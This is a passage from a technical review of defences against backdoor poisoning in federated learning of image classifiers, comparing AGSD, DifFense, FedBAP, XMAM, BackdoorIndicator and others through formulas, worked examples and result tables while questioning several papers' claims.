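To decide which group to trust, the server computes adversarial examples on the preliminary model, usually from 50 clean images, and feeds them to every client's model. The search rewards perturbations for causing mistakes and for making the model give different images the same label. A backdoor with a single target class makes it easy to do both. Since all clients' models receive the same examples, the server needs only one attack per round.

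For client *i*, the server records the spread of labels, σᵢ, and the confidence of the answers, ηᵢ. It combines them into a trust index:

$$\gamma_i = \mathrm{softmax}_i(\sigma) - e^{-W}\,\mathrm{softmax}_i(\eta).$$

Softmax turns the clients' values into positive numbers that add up to one. A wide spread of labels raises the index and high confidence lowers it. The server chooses the group with the higher average index, even if that group is smaller.

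The weight on confidence depends on *W*, which is the difference between the largest and smallest softmax values of σ divided by the difference between the mean and the smallest. Ali and colleagues intend *W* to be close to zero when all clients have similar spreads, so that confidence counts for more. But in the printed formula *W* is at least 1 whenever the spreads differ at all, because the maximum is never below the mean. If half of the clients have one spread and half another, *W* is 2 and the weight on confidence is 0.14, however small the difference between the spreads. With ten clients, the weight never exceeds 0.33.

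The spread also changes little when the labels are moderately concentrated. The definition doesn't specify how to combine the classes, but the natural reading is to take the standard deviation of "gave this label or did not" for each class and average the results. A ten-class model then has a spread of 0.30 if its labels are perfectly even, and 0.27 if it gives 40% of the examples to the target class and divides the rest evenly. Ali and colleagues report near-zero spreads for models with a BadNets backdoor, so those models must have given almost all the examples the same label. Their attack therefore had a much stronger effect than the 40% found in 2022, perhaps because it explicitly searched for a common label.

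Finally, AGSD keeps a trust history for each client. A client's score rises each time it is in the chosen group and falls each time it is in the other group. The server averages updates only from clients in the chosen group whose scores are above zero.

### Detection without an honest majority

Ali and colleagues used 100 clients, 45 of them malicious, and drew ten at random each round. Malicious clients outnumbered honest ones in about a quarter of such rounds. This makes the test harder for defences that trust the largest group of updates, such as FLAME, which groups them by direction.

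The table gives accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images, followed by the attack success rate (ASR). IBA, the last attack, uses adversarial perturbations to keep the poisoned model close to a clean one.

| Attack | Plain averaging | Multi-Krum | FLAME | AGSD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BadNets | 64% / 97% | 72% / 29% | 71% / 89% | 71% / 6% |
| Blend | 67% / 100% | 73% / 3% | 71% / 50% | 70% / 2% |
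| Neurotoxin | 69% / 73% | 69% / 97% | 43% / 90% | 71% / 5% |
| IBA | 73% / 73% | 73% / 6% | 73% / 42% | 70% / 9% |

AGSD was the only one of these defences to keep the ASR below 10% against all four attacks. It also did so on GTSRB and MNIST. Even when Ali and colleagues made 85% of the clients malicious, the ASR for BadNets stayed below 15%, though accuracy fell because AGSD had fewer honest updates to learn from.

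They also measured detection more directly by counting how often clients with a BadNets backdoor got into the average. AGSD admitted almost none, so its true detection rate was close to 100%, while FLAME admitted a significant share. They don't report a matching false detection rate for honest clients.

These results are not due to the adversarial examples alone, because AGSD also groups clients by their weights and tracks their past behaviour. In one GTSRB run, the trust index failed for a few rounds near round 80, when the poisoned updates scored higher than the honest ones. AGSD still kept the malicious clients out of the average because of their bad histories, but it also rejected the honest clients during those rounds. A defence that evaluated each round separately could have accepted the poisoned updates.

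### When clients have different data

The *Evil vs evil* abstract gives no results for non-IID data, so the AGSD experiments are the best available guide. Ali and colleagues varied α, the fraction of a class's images that go to one particular group of clients. A higher α makes the clients' data differ more. The table shows clean accuracy and ASR on GTSRB under a BadNets attack, with AGSD's probes made from traffic signs or from unrelated CIFAR-10 images.

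| α | Plain averaging | FLAME | AGSD, traffic signs | AGSD, CIFAR-10 images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 93% / 100% | 92% / 100% | 86% / 0% | 86% / 0% |
| 0.3 | 94% / 100% | 94% / 100% | 89% / 0% | 88% / 3% |
| 0.5 | 94% / 99% | 94% / 100% | 87% / 0% | 37% / 0% |
| 0.7 | 91% / 99% | 92% / 96% | 9% / 2% | 54% / 45% |
| 0.9 | 6% / 0% | 88% / 99% | 14% / 0% | 7% / 0% |

With mild differences, AGSD stopped the backdoor but reduced accuracy by several points. At α = 0.7 with traffic-sign probes, it reduced accuracy from 91% to 9%, though the resulting model would look like a success if judged by ASR alone. Ali and colleagues give a worst-case loss of 5% in their abstract, which doesn't hold for these experiments.

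Ali and colleagues blame occasional poisoned updates, which made training so unstable that the server stopped it early. Another possible cause is that AGSD rejected honest clients whose unusual data made their models favour a few classes. The false detection rate would show how much this contributed.

The problem also affects other defences that compare clients. In *Breaking the Illusion*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2025) point out that these defences usually expect benign clients to lie close together and malicious ones to be outliers, and argue that this holds only for IID data. Comparing clients on adversarial examples doesn't make the honest ones alike.

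### Attackers who know about the defence

Liu and colleagues write that EVE remains robust under adaptive attacks. The abstract doesn't describe the attacks, so the attacker may have tried to imitate honest behaviour on adversarial examples or merely changed the weights less. Imitation would be a much harder test of EVE. In *Hammer and Anvil* (2025), an adaptive attacker needed only one or two malicious clients out of 20 to break Krum and two other defences.

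AGSD's adaptive tests are easier to assess. Ali and colleagues tried a low-confidence attack, which trains the backdoor with softer labels to lower the model's confidence in its wrong answers. Its ASR was 100% with plain averaging and at most 7% with AGSD. They also tested an attack that repeatedly pulls the poisoned weights back towards those of an honestly trained model. AGSD reduced its ASR from 100% to 1% or less, which is good evidence that staying close to honest weights is not enough to evade AGSD.

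Two other attacks targeted the spread of labels more directly, but both were weak even with plain averaging. One planted several backdoors with different target classes. Its ASR reached only 28% with plain averaging and at most 15% with AGSD. The other adversarially trained the backdoored model to resist FGSM. With plain averaging, its ASR was only 20% and the global model's clean accuracy was just 21%. AGSD reduced the ASR to zero, but damage this severe is easy to notice, so the result is weak evidence of how AGSD would cope with a competent attacker using the same idea.

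Malicious clients could also behave honestly at first to build up trust. Ali and colleagues tested this with clients that behaved honestly for 30 rounds. A client takes part in about three of those rounds, so it can score up to three points, and each later rejection normally lowers its score by less than one point. AGSD would therefore not exclude a client based on its history immediately after it turned malicious. In the experiment, the trust index fell sharply as soon as the clients began sending poisoned updates, and AGSD detected them.

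### What the server needs

Both defences need to run each client's model separately, which standard secure aggregation prevents. The server also needs suitable images. EVE uses clean examples from the main task, which may be hard to obtain if federated learning is being used to keep such data private. AGSD needed only ten images against BadNets, and it can use images from another data set. With CIFAR-10 images as probes for traffic-sign models, the ASR stayed at or below 2% in the main tests, but this substitute was less reliable in the non-IID tests, where clients' data differ.

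If EVE keeps the largest group, it also needs an honest majority among the clients chosen in each round, which an honest majority in the whole population doesn't guarantee. AGSD avoids this requirement by trusting the models' behaviour instead, so it depends more heavily on backdoored models concentrating their labels.

AGSD took about five times as long per round as the other defences on GTSRB, but about the same time on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Ali and colleagues chose FGSM because it needs only one gradient step, and they leave PGD and other stronger attacks to future work. PGD might find backdoors that FGSM misses, but each extra gradient step would add to the server's computation.

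## Searching for inputs on which clients' models disagree

EVE and AGSD both compute adversarial examples that fool a model, then compare how the clients' models respond to them. An earlier defence, DifFense, compares the models more directly (Kim, Chen and Koushanfar, 2022, *Backdoor Defense in Federated Learning Using Differential Testing and Outlier Detection*). It searches for inputs that split the clients' predictions into two groups and treats the smaller group as suspect. In the paper's tests, DifFense caught every malicious update and wrongly flagged between 4% and 9% of the benign ones. But at most 6% of the clients in those tests were malicious, and DifFense can reject an honest client even when all the models almost agree.

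### How the search works

In differential testing, a method from software engineering, a tester gives the same input to several programs that should do the same job. Any difference in their outputs points to a fault in at least one of them. Pei, Cao and colleagues applied this to neural networks in *DeepXplore* (2017), using gradients to find inputs on which similar networks behave differently. The method suits clients' models because they start each round from the same weights.

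DifFense needs a few clean images, usually 20 in the experiments, and processes them one class at a time. Let *X* be a batch of images from one class. The server repeats these steps 20 times:

1. Run *X* through each client's model and average the class probabilities over the batch, which gives one list of probabilities per client.
2. Compress each list to two numbers with principal component analysis, a standard way to keep the directions in which data vary most. This step is optional.
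3. Split the clients into two groups with k-means, and call the centres of the larger and smaller groups μ₁ and μ₂.
4. Change the pixels so that the two centres move apart:

$$X \leftarrow X + s\,\nabla_X \|\mu_1(X) - \mu_2(X)\|_2.$$

The step size *s* was 0.5. The objective contains no label, so the search looks for disagreement whether or not any model makes a mistake. The printed algorithm also sets no limit on the size of the perturbation, so the final images may differ greatly from the originals.

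A backdoor makes disagreement easy to create, because pixel changes that activate it raise the target class's score in the malicious model but not in the honest models. Kim and colleagues show one round in which the attacker's model gave the target class an unusually high probability on the inputs the search found, even though the search doesn't specify that class.

They also write that DifFense would work if clients encrypted their weights, because the server needs only the models' outputs. This is doubtful, because step 4 uses the gradient of the outputs with respect to the pixels, and computing it exactly requires the weights. Without them, the server would have to estimate the gradient from many extra queries, which the paper doesn't test.

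### From disagreement to rejection

After the search, the server gives each client in the smaller group a score equal to the distance between the two groups' centres. Each client in the larger group gets a score equal to twice the length of that group's standard deviation, a rough measure of how far its members are from their centre. The server repeats this for every image class and averages each client's scores.

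It then looks for outliers. Let *q* be the distance of a client's average score from the median score, and *M*₁ the median of these distances over all clients. The server accepts every client whose *q* is at most *M*₁. If *h* is the share of clients above *M*₁, and *M*₂ is the median *q* among them, the server divides their distances by

$$D = (1-h)\,M_1 + h\,M_2$$

and rejects any client for which *q*/*D* exceeds 3.

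Suppose that at the end of the search, five clients' models give these average probabilities for a batch of cat pictures. The example leaves out the optional compression.

| Client | Aeroplane | Cat | Dog |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10% | 60% | 30% |
| B | 10% | 70% | 20% |
| C | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| D | 20% | 70% | 10% |
| E | 70% | 20% | 10% |

K-means puts E in a group of its own. The centre of the other four is (0.15, 0.65, 0.20), and E's score is its distance from that centre, 0.72. The standard deviations of the three columns among A to D are 0.05, 0.05 and 0.07. These form a vector of length 0.10, so A to D score 0.20 each. The median score is 0.20, so *q* is 0.52 for E and zero for the rest, and *M*₁ is zero. One client in five has a *q* above *M*₁, so *D* is 0.2 × 0.52 = 0.104. E's ratio is 0.52/0.104 = 5, and the server rejects E.

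This result does not depend on the distance. Suppose E is honest and gives 30% to aeroplane, 50% to cat and 20% to dog. K-means still isolates E, but E now scores 0.212, barely more than the others' 0.20. Its *q* is 0.012 and *D* is a fifth of that, so the ratio is again 5.

With a single split, the ratio is always the number of clients divided by the size of the smaller group. In a round of ten clients, the server rejects a smaller group of one, two or three clients, however close it is to the larger group. It accepts a smaller group of four, for which the ratio is 2.5, even if all four are attackers and their predictions are extreme.

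Distance matters again when the clients split differently on different classes. Suppose that on a batch of dog pictures the original E and the honest client A form the smaller group and score 0.50, while B, C and D score 0.20. The scores averaged over both batches are 0.61 for E, 0.35 for A and 0.20 for the rest. *D* is then 0.4 × 0.28 = 0.11, and the ratios are 3.7 for E and 1.3 for A. The server rejects only E, which stood out on both classes. This is consistent with the experiments, where the false detection rate with 20 images was 8.9% when they came from one or two classes and 4.4% when they came from ten.

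### Attacks and detection rates

Kim and colleagues simulated 50 clients, ten of which took part in each round. One, two or three of the 50 were malicious. The attackers used model replacement, with a penalty for moving far from the previous global model, and multiplied their change to the model by ten. If several attackers took part in the same round, they divided the factor of ten between them.

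The pixel-pattern attack put a small white square in the corner of images from Fashion-MNIST or CIFAR-10. The semantic attack, used only on CIFAR-10, trained the model to label green cars, cars with racing stripes and cars in front of striped walls as aeroplanes. The table gives the highest attack success rate (ASR) for the semantic attack after the global model had reached 85% accuracy. The coordinate-wise median defence takes the median of the clients' values for each weight.

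| Attackers among 50 clients | Plain averaging | Multi-Krum | Coordinate-wise median | DifFense |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100% | 34.8% | 45.9% | 10.5% |
| 2 | 99.9% | 96.8% | 94.5% | 11.9% |
| 3 | 100% | 98.8% | 96.8% | 15.5% |

DifFense's true detection rate was 100% throughout. Its false detection rate was 5% for the pixel pattern on both data sets and below 7% for the semantic attack. Since DifFense detected every poisoned update, the remaining ASR of 10–16% must come from ordinary mistakes. The semantic test used only 15 held-out photographs, flipped and cropped at random, and a clean model may well mistake a few unusual cars for aeroplanes.

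Small differences between these results mean little, because two experiments with nominally the same settings gave average ASRs of 0.41% and 5.34%. With two attackers, DifFense's final accuracy was 84.1%, compared with 89.7% for plain averaging, and the paper doesn't explain the drop.

The outlier rule mattered as much as the search. On the semantic attack, the standard version of the test, which divides every distance by *M*₁, also caught all the malicious updates but flagged 23% of the benign ones. A version with separate cut-offs above and below the median flagged 1.2% of benign updates but missed every malicious one.

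The tenfold scaling makes the perfect detection rate less impressive. The server tests the submitted model, whose weights have moved ten times as far as those of the backdoored model the attacker trained. This scaling alone might make the model disagree with the others, regardless of what it learned. Testing an honest update multiplied by ten would have shown how much of the disagreement came from scaling, but the paper reports no such control. Attackers who send unscaled updates over many rounds would be a harder test.

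All these results are for mildly non-IID data, drawn from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter 0.9. Kim and colleagues conjecture that poisoning makes models differ more deeply than uneven data does, but they didn't test this by varying the parameter. Whether they are right matters more for DifFense than for a defence with fixed probes, because DifFense's search will enlarge any difference it finds. If the most unusual model belongs to an honest client who photographs only dogs, the search will look for inputs that set that client apart.

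### Rounds without an attacker

Kim and colleagues take the presence of attackers as their null hypothesis, whereas an ordinary statistical test would start from the assumption that every client is honest. K-means always produces two groups, and the method treats the smaller one as malicious unless the two are close together.

In their main experiments, one of the 50 clients was malicious and ten were drawn at random each round, so the attacker was absent from 80% of rounds. The false detection rate of 6.7% for the semantic attack is an average over all rounds. If every false alarm fell in a round without an attacker, 8.4% of the honest clients in those rounds were wrongly flagged.

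The experiment with images from one class fits the calculation above, in which only the size of the smaller group matters. Its false detection rate of 8.9% means that the server rejected about 1.1 honest clients per attack-free round on average. We would expect this rate if k-means usually put one client in a group by itself and the server rejected that client.

Losing one client in ten does little harm if it is a different client each time. With one attacker, DifFense's final accuracy on CIFAR-10 was within a percentage point of plain averaging's. The harm could be much greater if the server kept rejecting the same few clients, since the model would never learn from their data. The paper doesn't report whether the false alarms fell on the same clients, and it includes no training run without an attacker.

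Other defences require more evidence before excluding a client. *FedDefender* (Gill, Anwar and Gulzar, 2023) compares the clients' neuron activations on random probes and also picks one suspect per probe, but the server excludes a client completely only if it is the suspect on more than a set share of the probes. In a test with 20 honest clients, Gill, Anwar and Gulzar report hardly any false positives, presumably because the suspect varied from probe to probe.

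Han, Wu and colleagues (2023) argue in *Kick Bad Guys Out!* that real attacks are rare, so a defence should not interfere with ordinary rounds. Their server first checks whether each client's weights point in roughly the same direction as the last global model and the client's own previous submission. It looks for outliers only if some client fails this check. A server could run the same check before a disagreement search, although a backdoor that barely changes the weights would pass.

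### Keeping a record of each client

DifFense carries no information over from one round to the next. This did no harm over 300 rounds in which it missed no malicious updates, but even a low miss rate can let a backdoor build up over time. In *Towards a Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning*, Wang, Hayase and colleagues (2022) trained a model on handwritten digits for 12,000 rounds with 3% malicious clients. The ASR eventually approached 100% with every existing defence they tried, including Multi-Krum and FLAME. They call this backdoor leakage.

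Failing to catch a poisoned update could be especially damaging for DifFense. Once the global model contains the backdoor, honest clients start their training from it, and their models may respond to the same inputs as the attacker's model. This would reduce the disagreement that the search depends on.

AGSD does keep a record, in the form of each client's trust history. Let *r* be a client's trust index divided by the highest index in the round. If AGSD chooses the client's group, the history rises by *r*, and if it rejects the group, the history falls by 1 − *r*. For a client with a constant *r* that AGSD accepts in a fraction *a* of its rounds, the average change per round is

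$$a r - (1-a)(1-r) = a + r - 1.$$

An honest client with *r* = 0.95 therefore gains trust as long as AGSD accepts it more than 5% of the time. Ali and colleagues designed the rule this way because AGSD splits the clients and rejects one group even in rounds without an attacker. Such a rejection lowers an honest client's trust by only 0.05 points.

The same leniency helps an attacker whose backdoor is hard to detect. A malicious client with *r* = 0.6 loses trust only if AGSD rejects it in more than 60% of its rounds, and with *r* = 0.9 the threshold rises to 90%. Although the history can correct occasional errors in the trust index, it can't expose a client whose responses are almost the same as an honest client's.

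In Ali and colleagues' tests without an attack, AGSD lowered accuracy compared with plain averaging, from 99% to 98% on MNIST, from 74% to 72% on CIFAR-10 and from 93% to 90% on GTSRB. Its advantage under attack was clearest on MNIST. With 45% malicious clients, BadNets, Blend and IBA each reached an attack success rate of 100% against all six rival defences and 0% against AGSD.

### FedBAP: training honest clients on perturbed images

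A server can also use perturbations without flagging or rejecting any client's update. *FedBAP* (Yan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) has the clients also train on perturbed images, so that the global model stops relying on the trigger.

The defence starts halfway through training, at round 100 of 200 in the main experiments, when the global model may already have a backdoor. Each client first looks for a small patch that makes the model give most images the same label. The patch consists of a mask *M*, which sets how much of each pixel it covers, and a pattern Δ, so that an image *x* becomes (1 − *M*)·*x* + *M*·Δ. For each class *c* in turn, the client minimises

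$$L\big(f((1-M)\cdot x + M\cdot\Delta),\,c\big) + \lambda\|M\|,$$

where *f* is the model, *L* is the classification loss and λ sets the penalty for a large mask. The client keeps the smallest mask that works on at least 90% of its images. This borrows the principle of the older detector Neural Cleanse, that a backdoor's target class needs a much smaller patch than any other class. The server averages the clients' masks and keeps the pixels where the average is at least 0.5.

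Each client then computes its own pattern for the shared mask, choosing the pattern that most changes the model's features. The result resembles an untargeted adversarial perturbation confined to one patch. From then on, honest clients put the patch on their training images, keep the correct labels, and train on these images for ten passes before the usual two passes on clean data.

The mask and the patterns stay the same in all later rounds. The server also stores a scaling factor and the recent losses on patched images. Yan and colleagues say the factor controls the strength of the perturbation, but in their algorithm it multiplies the training loss and leaves the pixels unchanged.

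They compared FedBAP with six other defences. The table gives the ASR on CIFAR-10, averaged over the last 20 rounds, when 10% of clients were malicious. A3FL is an attack that optimises its trigger to survive attempts to unlearn it. FLIP is an earlier defence in which honest clients train on reconstructed triggers.

| Defence | BadNets, IID | BadNets, non-IID | A3FL, non-IID |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
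| Plain averaging | 99.1% | 97.9% | 100% |
| Multi-Krum | 3.5% | 56.1% | 99.7% |
| FLAME | 3.5% | 93.4% | 100% |
| FLIP | 10.3% | 4.4% | 100% |
| FedBAP | 2.2% | 1.6% | 2.4% |

Multi-Krum and FLAME, which compare the clients' updates, stopped BadNets on IID data but did much worse when the clients' data differed. The two defences that change the honest clients' training stopped BadNets in both settings, but only FedBAP also stopped A3FL.

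The adversarial part of FedBAP contributed little to this. When Yan and colleagues replaced the computed pattern with a random one in the same place, the ASR for BadNets on non-IID data rose only from 1.6% to 2.3%. Without the adaptive scaling factor, it was 97.3%. The defence seems to depend mainly on clients training hard enough on correctly labelled images with something covering the trigger's position.

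FedBAP also raised clean accuracy from 85.8% to 90.0%, which Yan and colleagues attribute to more robust training. Extra training is a simpler explanation, since FedBAP's clients make twelve passes over their data per round, compared with two for the other defences. Without adaptive scaling, FedBAP left the backdoor intact but still raised accuracy to 89.5%.

The server must also choose how fast the scaling factor grows. In tests with up to 40% malicious clients, Yan and colleagues set this step separately for each attack, although the attack would be unknown in a real deployment. They used 1 for BadNets, 1.5 for LP, which poisons only a few layers, and 3 for A3FL. With 40% of clients using A3FL, the backdoor came back at steps below 3, and a step of 4 noticeably reduced accuracy.

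The attackers in these experiments used triggers that a mask can cover, such as a 5 × 5 patch. The paper doesn't test backdoors like Blend or WaNet, which change the whole image and so leave no small region to find. An attacker who moved the trigger after round 100 might also evade the defense, because the clients never update the mask. Finding the mask also takes a lot of computation, since each client makes 100 passes over its data for every class, or 1,000 passes on CIFAR-10 and 10,000 on CIFAR-100.

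In FedBAP, however, the server only needs to average everything it receives (the updates, masks and losses), so FedBAP could in principle run under secure aggregation, unlike DifFense and AGSD.

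## Detecting poisoned updates with inputs that are not adversarial

EVE, AGSD and DifFense all use gradients to compute inputs that make clients' models misbehave or disagree. Two other defences compare the models' behaviour without computing such inputs. XMAM feeds every client's update the same meaningless matrix. BackdoorIndicator teaches the global model an extra task before sending it out, then checks which clients' training has preserved that task. In its main test against disguised poisoned updates, it caught 96–99% of them but also flagged 15–21% of the honest updates. A probe therefore doesn't have to be adversarial to expose a backdoor. It is less clear which kind works better, because neither defence's developers compared it with adversarial probes.

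### XMAM: one matrix for every update

Zhang, Hei and colleagues (2022), in *XMAM*, wanted a defence for servers that have no data at all. In each round, the server does the following:

1. It takes each client's change in weights and loads it into the network as if it were a complete set of weights.
2. It feeds the network a matrix the size of an image and records the softmax output, which is one probability per class.
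3. It groups the clients' outputs with HDBSCAN, a clustering method that finds dense groups and determines their number itself.
4. It averages the updates in the largest group.

Zhang and colleagues chose HDBSCAN over k-means because a round may contain no attackers.

Using only the change in weights removes what the clients' models have in common. In a network with one weight, if training moves the weight from 0.50 to 0.60 and the input is 1, the update gives an output of 0.10, which is the difference between the new and old models' outputs. This equality doesn't hold for networks with several layers, so the update's output may not reflect what a client's model has learned.

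According to the paper's appendix, a malicious change to a weight alters the softmax output. In its small example network, this does not hold for some weights when all entries of the input matrix are equal, as they are in the matrix of ones used in the experiments. This probably matters little, because real networks have separate final weights for each class and can respond differently even to a uniform input. A bigger gap is that honest training also changes weights, so the argument explains why updates give different outputs but not why the poisoned ones should form their own group.

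The size of the update may be part of the answer. In a nine-layer network without bias terms or normalisation, halving every weight divides the final scores by 2⁹, or 512, and the softmax then gives every class nearly the same probability. An attacker who shrinks an update to hide it could therefore make it stand out. If the network has bias terms, those in the last layer would supply most of the remaining signal. Training raises them for classes common in the client's data, so they could expose a client that has relabelled many images as one class, or make an honest client with uneven data look malicious.

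### What XMAM stopped and what it missed

The experiments used MNIST and CIFAR-10 with non-IID data. The server received 30 updates per round, six of them malicious. Besides patches and green cars labelled as birds, Zhang and colleagues tested an edge-case backdoor, which mislabels rare images, in this case Southwest Airlines planes labelled as trucks. Some attackers also disguised their updates by shrinking them to a small fixed length or by penalising distance from the global model during training.

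Multi-Krum stopped the undisguised attacks but failed against both disguises. XMAM stopped every attack and kept accuracy close to that of plain averaging without an attack. Krum, which keeps only one update per round, also stopped every attack but learned more slowly. When Zhang and colleagues increased the share of malicious clients, XMAM tolerated 45% with undisguised updates and about 30% with shrunken ones. XMAM compared the outputs in 0.008 seconds, while Multi-Krum took 117 seconds because it has to compare millions of weights.

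These results are attack success rates and don't include true or false detection rates for individual updates. The green-car figures also need to be compared with a baseline, because a clean model already labelled 29% of green cars as birds.

One test suggests that XMAM detects unusual updates rather than harmful ones. The attackers all submitted the previous round's global update, shifted slightly in the opposite direction to slow training. XMAM rejected them even when the shift was only 10⁻¹⁰. Zhang and colleagues count this as robustness, but an update that close to the previous average does almost no harm. XMAM may have rejected these updates only because the attackers' identical submissions formed a tight group.

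Zhang and colleagues say that XMAM may fail early in training, when honest updates differ most, and that it occasionally misses malicious updates later. They consider occasional misses tolerable because a backdoor takes many rounds to establish. This reasoning is open to doubt because backdoor leakage builds up over thousands of rounds, and their experiments ran for only 100.

### BackdoorIndicator: a task planted by the server

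Li and Dai, in *BackdoorIndicator* (2024), begin with an experiment on a single CIFAR-10 model. They planted a backdoor for cars in front of striped walls and then stopped poisoning. The backdoor faded as ordinary training continued. In a second run, they planted a pixel-pattern backdoor with the same target class after the first one, and the first backdoor survived.

Li and Dai suggest that triggered images look unlike genuine members of the target class, so training on them teaches the network to assign unusual inputs to that class. This also preserves an earlier backdoor that uses different unusual inputs. Honest training includes no such examples and gradually overwrites the association. Li and Dai have no theoretical proof of this and warn that it may not hold for every pair of backdoors.

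The server can use the effect by planting the first "backdoor" itself:

1. It collects images from classes outside the clients' task, such as 800 CIFAR-100 images for a CIFAR-10 model, and gives each a random label from the model's own classes.
2. It briefly trains the global model on these images, with a penalty for moving far from the previous weights.
3. It sends the model to the clients, who train it as usual.
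4. It measures each returned model's accuracy on the planted images, separately for each label.
5. It rejects any update whose accuracy on its best label reaches a threshold, which is 95% for CIFAR-10.

The server also has to correct for batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network using running averages from the training data. These averages shift during the clients' training, which can make the planted task look lost when the model still retains it. The server saves the averages from step 2 and restores them before testing. It sends the model out with the averages from before step 2 so that the planted task doesn't disturb the main one.

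The server needs to test each label separately because the attacker's target class is unknown. Suppose there are 80 planted images for each of ten labels. A malicious client targeting "bird" returns a model that gets 78 of the 80 bird-labelled images right, but only 45 of the 80 for each of the other nine labels. Its overall accuracy is 483 out of 800, or 60%, which looks unremarkable, but its accuracy on "bird" is 97.5%, so the server rejects the update and identifies "bird" as the likely target.

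The planted task did little harm to ordinary accuracy, which stayed within about 3.5 percentage points of the undefended model's in all 48 CIFAR-10 comparisons. Accuracy averaged 84.8% with the penalty in step 2 and 76.1% without it.

### When poisoned updates look honest

In the main CIFAR-10 experiments, the server drew ten clients per round, one of them malicious. The clients' data were highly non-IID (Dirichlet parameter 0.2). Honest clients used a learning rate of 0.05. An attacker with a lower rate changes the weights less at each training step, so its model stays closer to the global model, sometimes closer than the honest clients' models. The table gives results for a pixel-pattern backdoor that the attacker planted over 250 rounds.

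| Attacker's learning rate | No defence: ASR | FLAME: true / false / ASR | BackdoorIndicator: true / false / ASR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 67% | 0% / 44% / 83% | 98% / 20% / 12% |
| 0.025 | 78% | 2% / 44% / 88% | 99% / 15% / 16% |
| 0.04 | 79% | 39% / 40% / 91% | 96% / 21% / 19% |
| 0.055 | 88% | 100% / 34% / 13% | 98% / 21% / 10% |

FLAME, which compares weights, detected every poisoned update at the highest rate and none at the lowest. At the three lower rates, the attack success rate was higher with FLAME than with no defence. Its false detection rates are consistent with rejecting four of the ten clients every round. When all four are honest, the attacker's update gains weight in the average.

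BackdoorIndicator's true detection rate hardly depended on the attacker's learning rate in this setting. It wrongly rejected between one and two of the nine honest clients per round, so more than half of the clients it excluded were honest. A possible explanation is that a client with mostly dog pictures can preserve the planted images labelled "dog" without malicious intent. The results partly support this, since the false detection rate fell to 7% on more even data (Dirichlet parameter 0.9) when the attacker's learning rate was 0.025.

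At the attacker's highest learning rate, however, BackdoorIndicator did much worse on the more even data. It caught 90% of poisoned updates, but the 10% it missed were enough for the ASR to reach 56%. Larger training steps also erase the planted task faster. The false detection rate was 19%, even though the attacker's learning rate has no direct effect on how honest clients train. Once the backdoor was in the global model, it may have helped the planted task survive in honest clients' copies too.

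The type of backdoor and the stage of training mattered more. The next table gives true and false detection rates for ordinary poisoning and for Chameleon, an attack that makes backdoors last longer by adjusting the features of poisoned images. Each column heading gives the round in which the attack began.

| Backdoor | Ordinary, round 400 | Ordinary, round 1,200 | Chameleon, round 400 | Chameleon, round 1,200 |
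| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pixel pattern | 95% / 26% | 99% / 15% | 74% / 25% | 82% / 19% |
| Blend | 64% / 37% | 84% / 25% | 53% / 27% | 69% / 22% |
| Edge-case | 64% / 26% | 73% / 23% | 28% / 28% | 78% / 19% |
| Striped walls | 72% / 26% | 86% / 24% | 17% / 25% | 64% / 21% |

For two of the early Chameleon attacks, BackdoorIndicator did no better than random rejection at picking out malicious updates. Those attacks were also fairly weak, with ASRs of 41% (edge-case) and 21% (striped walls) without any defence.

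Li and Dai's results include exceptions to their claim that BackdoorIndicator left the lowest ASR in every setting. When attackers used Neurotoxin to plant a pixel pattern from round 400, the ASR was 33% with BackdoorIndicator and 28% with FoolsGold, which gives less weight to clients whose updates resemble one another. However, FoolsGold penalised nearly half of the honest clients in that test.

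BackdoorIndicator tests each update separately, so it doesn't need an honest majority. When 60% of the clients in each round were malicious, its true detection rate was 94% and its false detection rate was 19%.

### How much the planted images matter

The server can use almost any images for the planted task, but some cause many more false alarms. With CIFAR-100 images, BackdoorIndicator caught 96% of poisoned updates and wrongly flagged 22% of honest ones. With random noise, the rates were 90% and 41%.

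Using too few images also causes false alarms. With 100 images instead of 800, the false detection rate rose from 22% to 53%. Chance could explain much of this increase. Suppose an honest model has an 80% chance of retaining each planted image. With ten images per label, it reaches the 95% threshold for a label only if it gets all ten right, which has a probability of 11%. Because there are ten labels, the server would reject the model about 68% of the time. With 80 images per label, the rejection rate would be around 0.1%. Most of the false alarms with 800 images therefore probably come from honest clients whose training preserves one label.

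### Does the probe have to be adversarial?

XMAM and BackdoorIndicator use very different evidence from EVE or AGSD. An adversarial probe needs a perturbation that activates the backdoor in the submitted model. BackdoorIndicator instead measures a side effect of the attacker's training, so it doesn't need to find anything resembling the trigger. This may explain why it did best on pixel patterns, while small perturbations seldom activated patch backdoors in the vision transformers that Karayalçin and colleagues tested. The BackdoorIndicator experiments didn't include WaNet, which those perturbations activated more readily. The two kinds of probe might therefore detect different attacks.

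The closest existing comparison is with DeepSight, a defence that combines clients' predicted scores with features of their weights. In the pixel-pattern test, DeepSight caught only 6% of the poisoned updates, while BackdoorIndicator caught 99%. DeepSight doesn't use adversarial examples, so this result is weak evidence about EVE or AGSD.

A direct test would run all the methods on the same updates. The server would plant the indicator task in every round and save each returned model. Researchers would then measure the models' responses to the planted images, a matrix of ones, ordinary clean images and PGD examples computed from those clean images. They would set each method's threshold to flag, say, 5% of honest updates and compare the share of poisoned updates each method detected. If the clean images separated poisoned models from honest ones as well as their adversarial versions did,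 the perturbations would add nothing. The researchers would also need a second run without the planted task, in case planting it changes how the models respond to the other probes.

### Newer detectors: weights in 2025, behaviour in 2026

In *Sibai*, Götz, Krauß and Dmitrienko (2025) again used model weights. They trained a Siamese network, which consists of two identical networks that process two clients' models side by side. Its inputs are compressed sections of each model's weights and their distances from the global model. A second, smaller network turns the distance between the two networks' outputs into a probability that one of the clients is malicious. Götz and colleagues report that Sibai outperformed eight recent defences.

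*Supplementary Material for Sibai* gives detection results for moderately non-IID data, covering four kinds of backdoor and an attack that assigns random labels. When half of each attacker's data was poisoned, Sibai caught every malicious model without a false alarm. When a smaller share was poisoned, it missed one model with a semantic backdoor.

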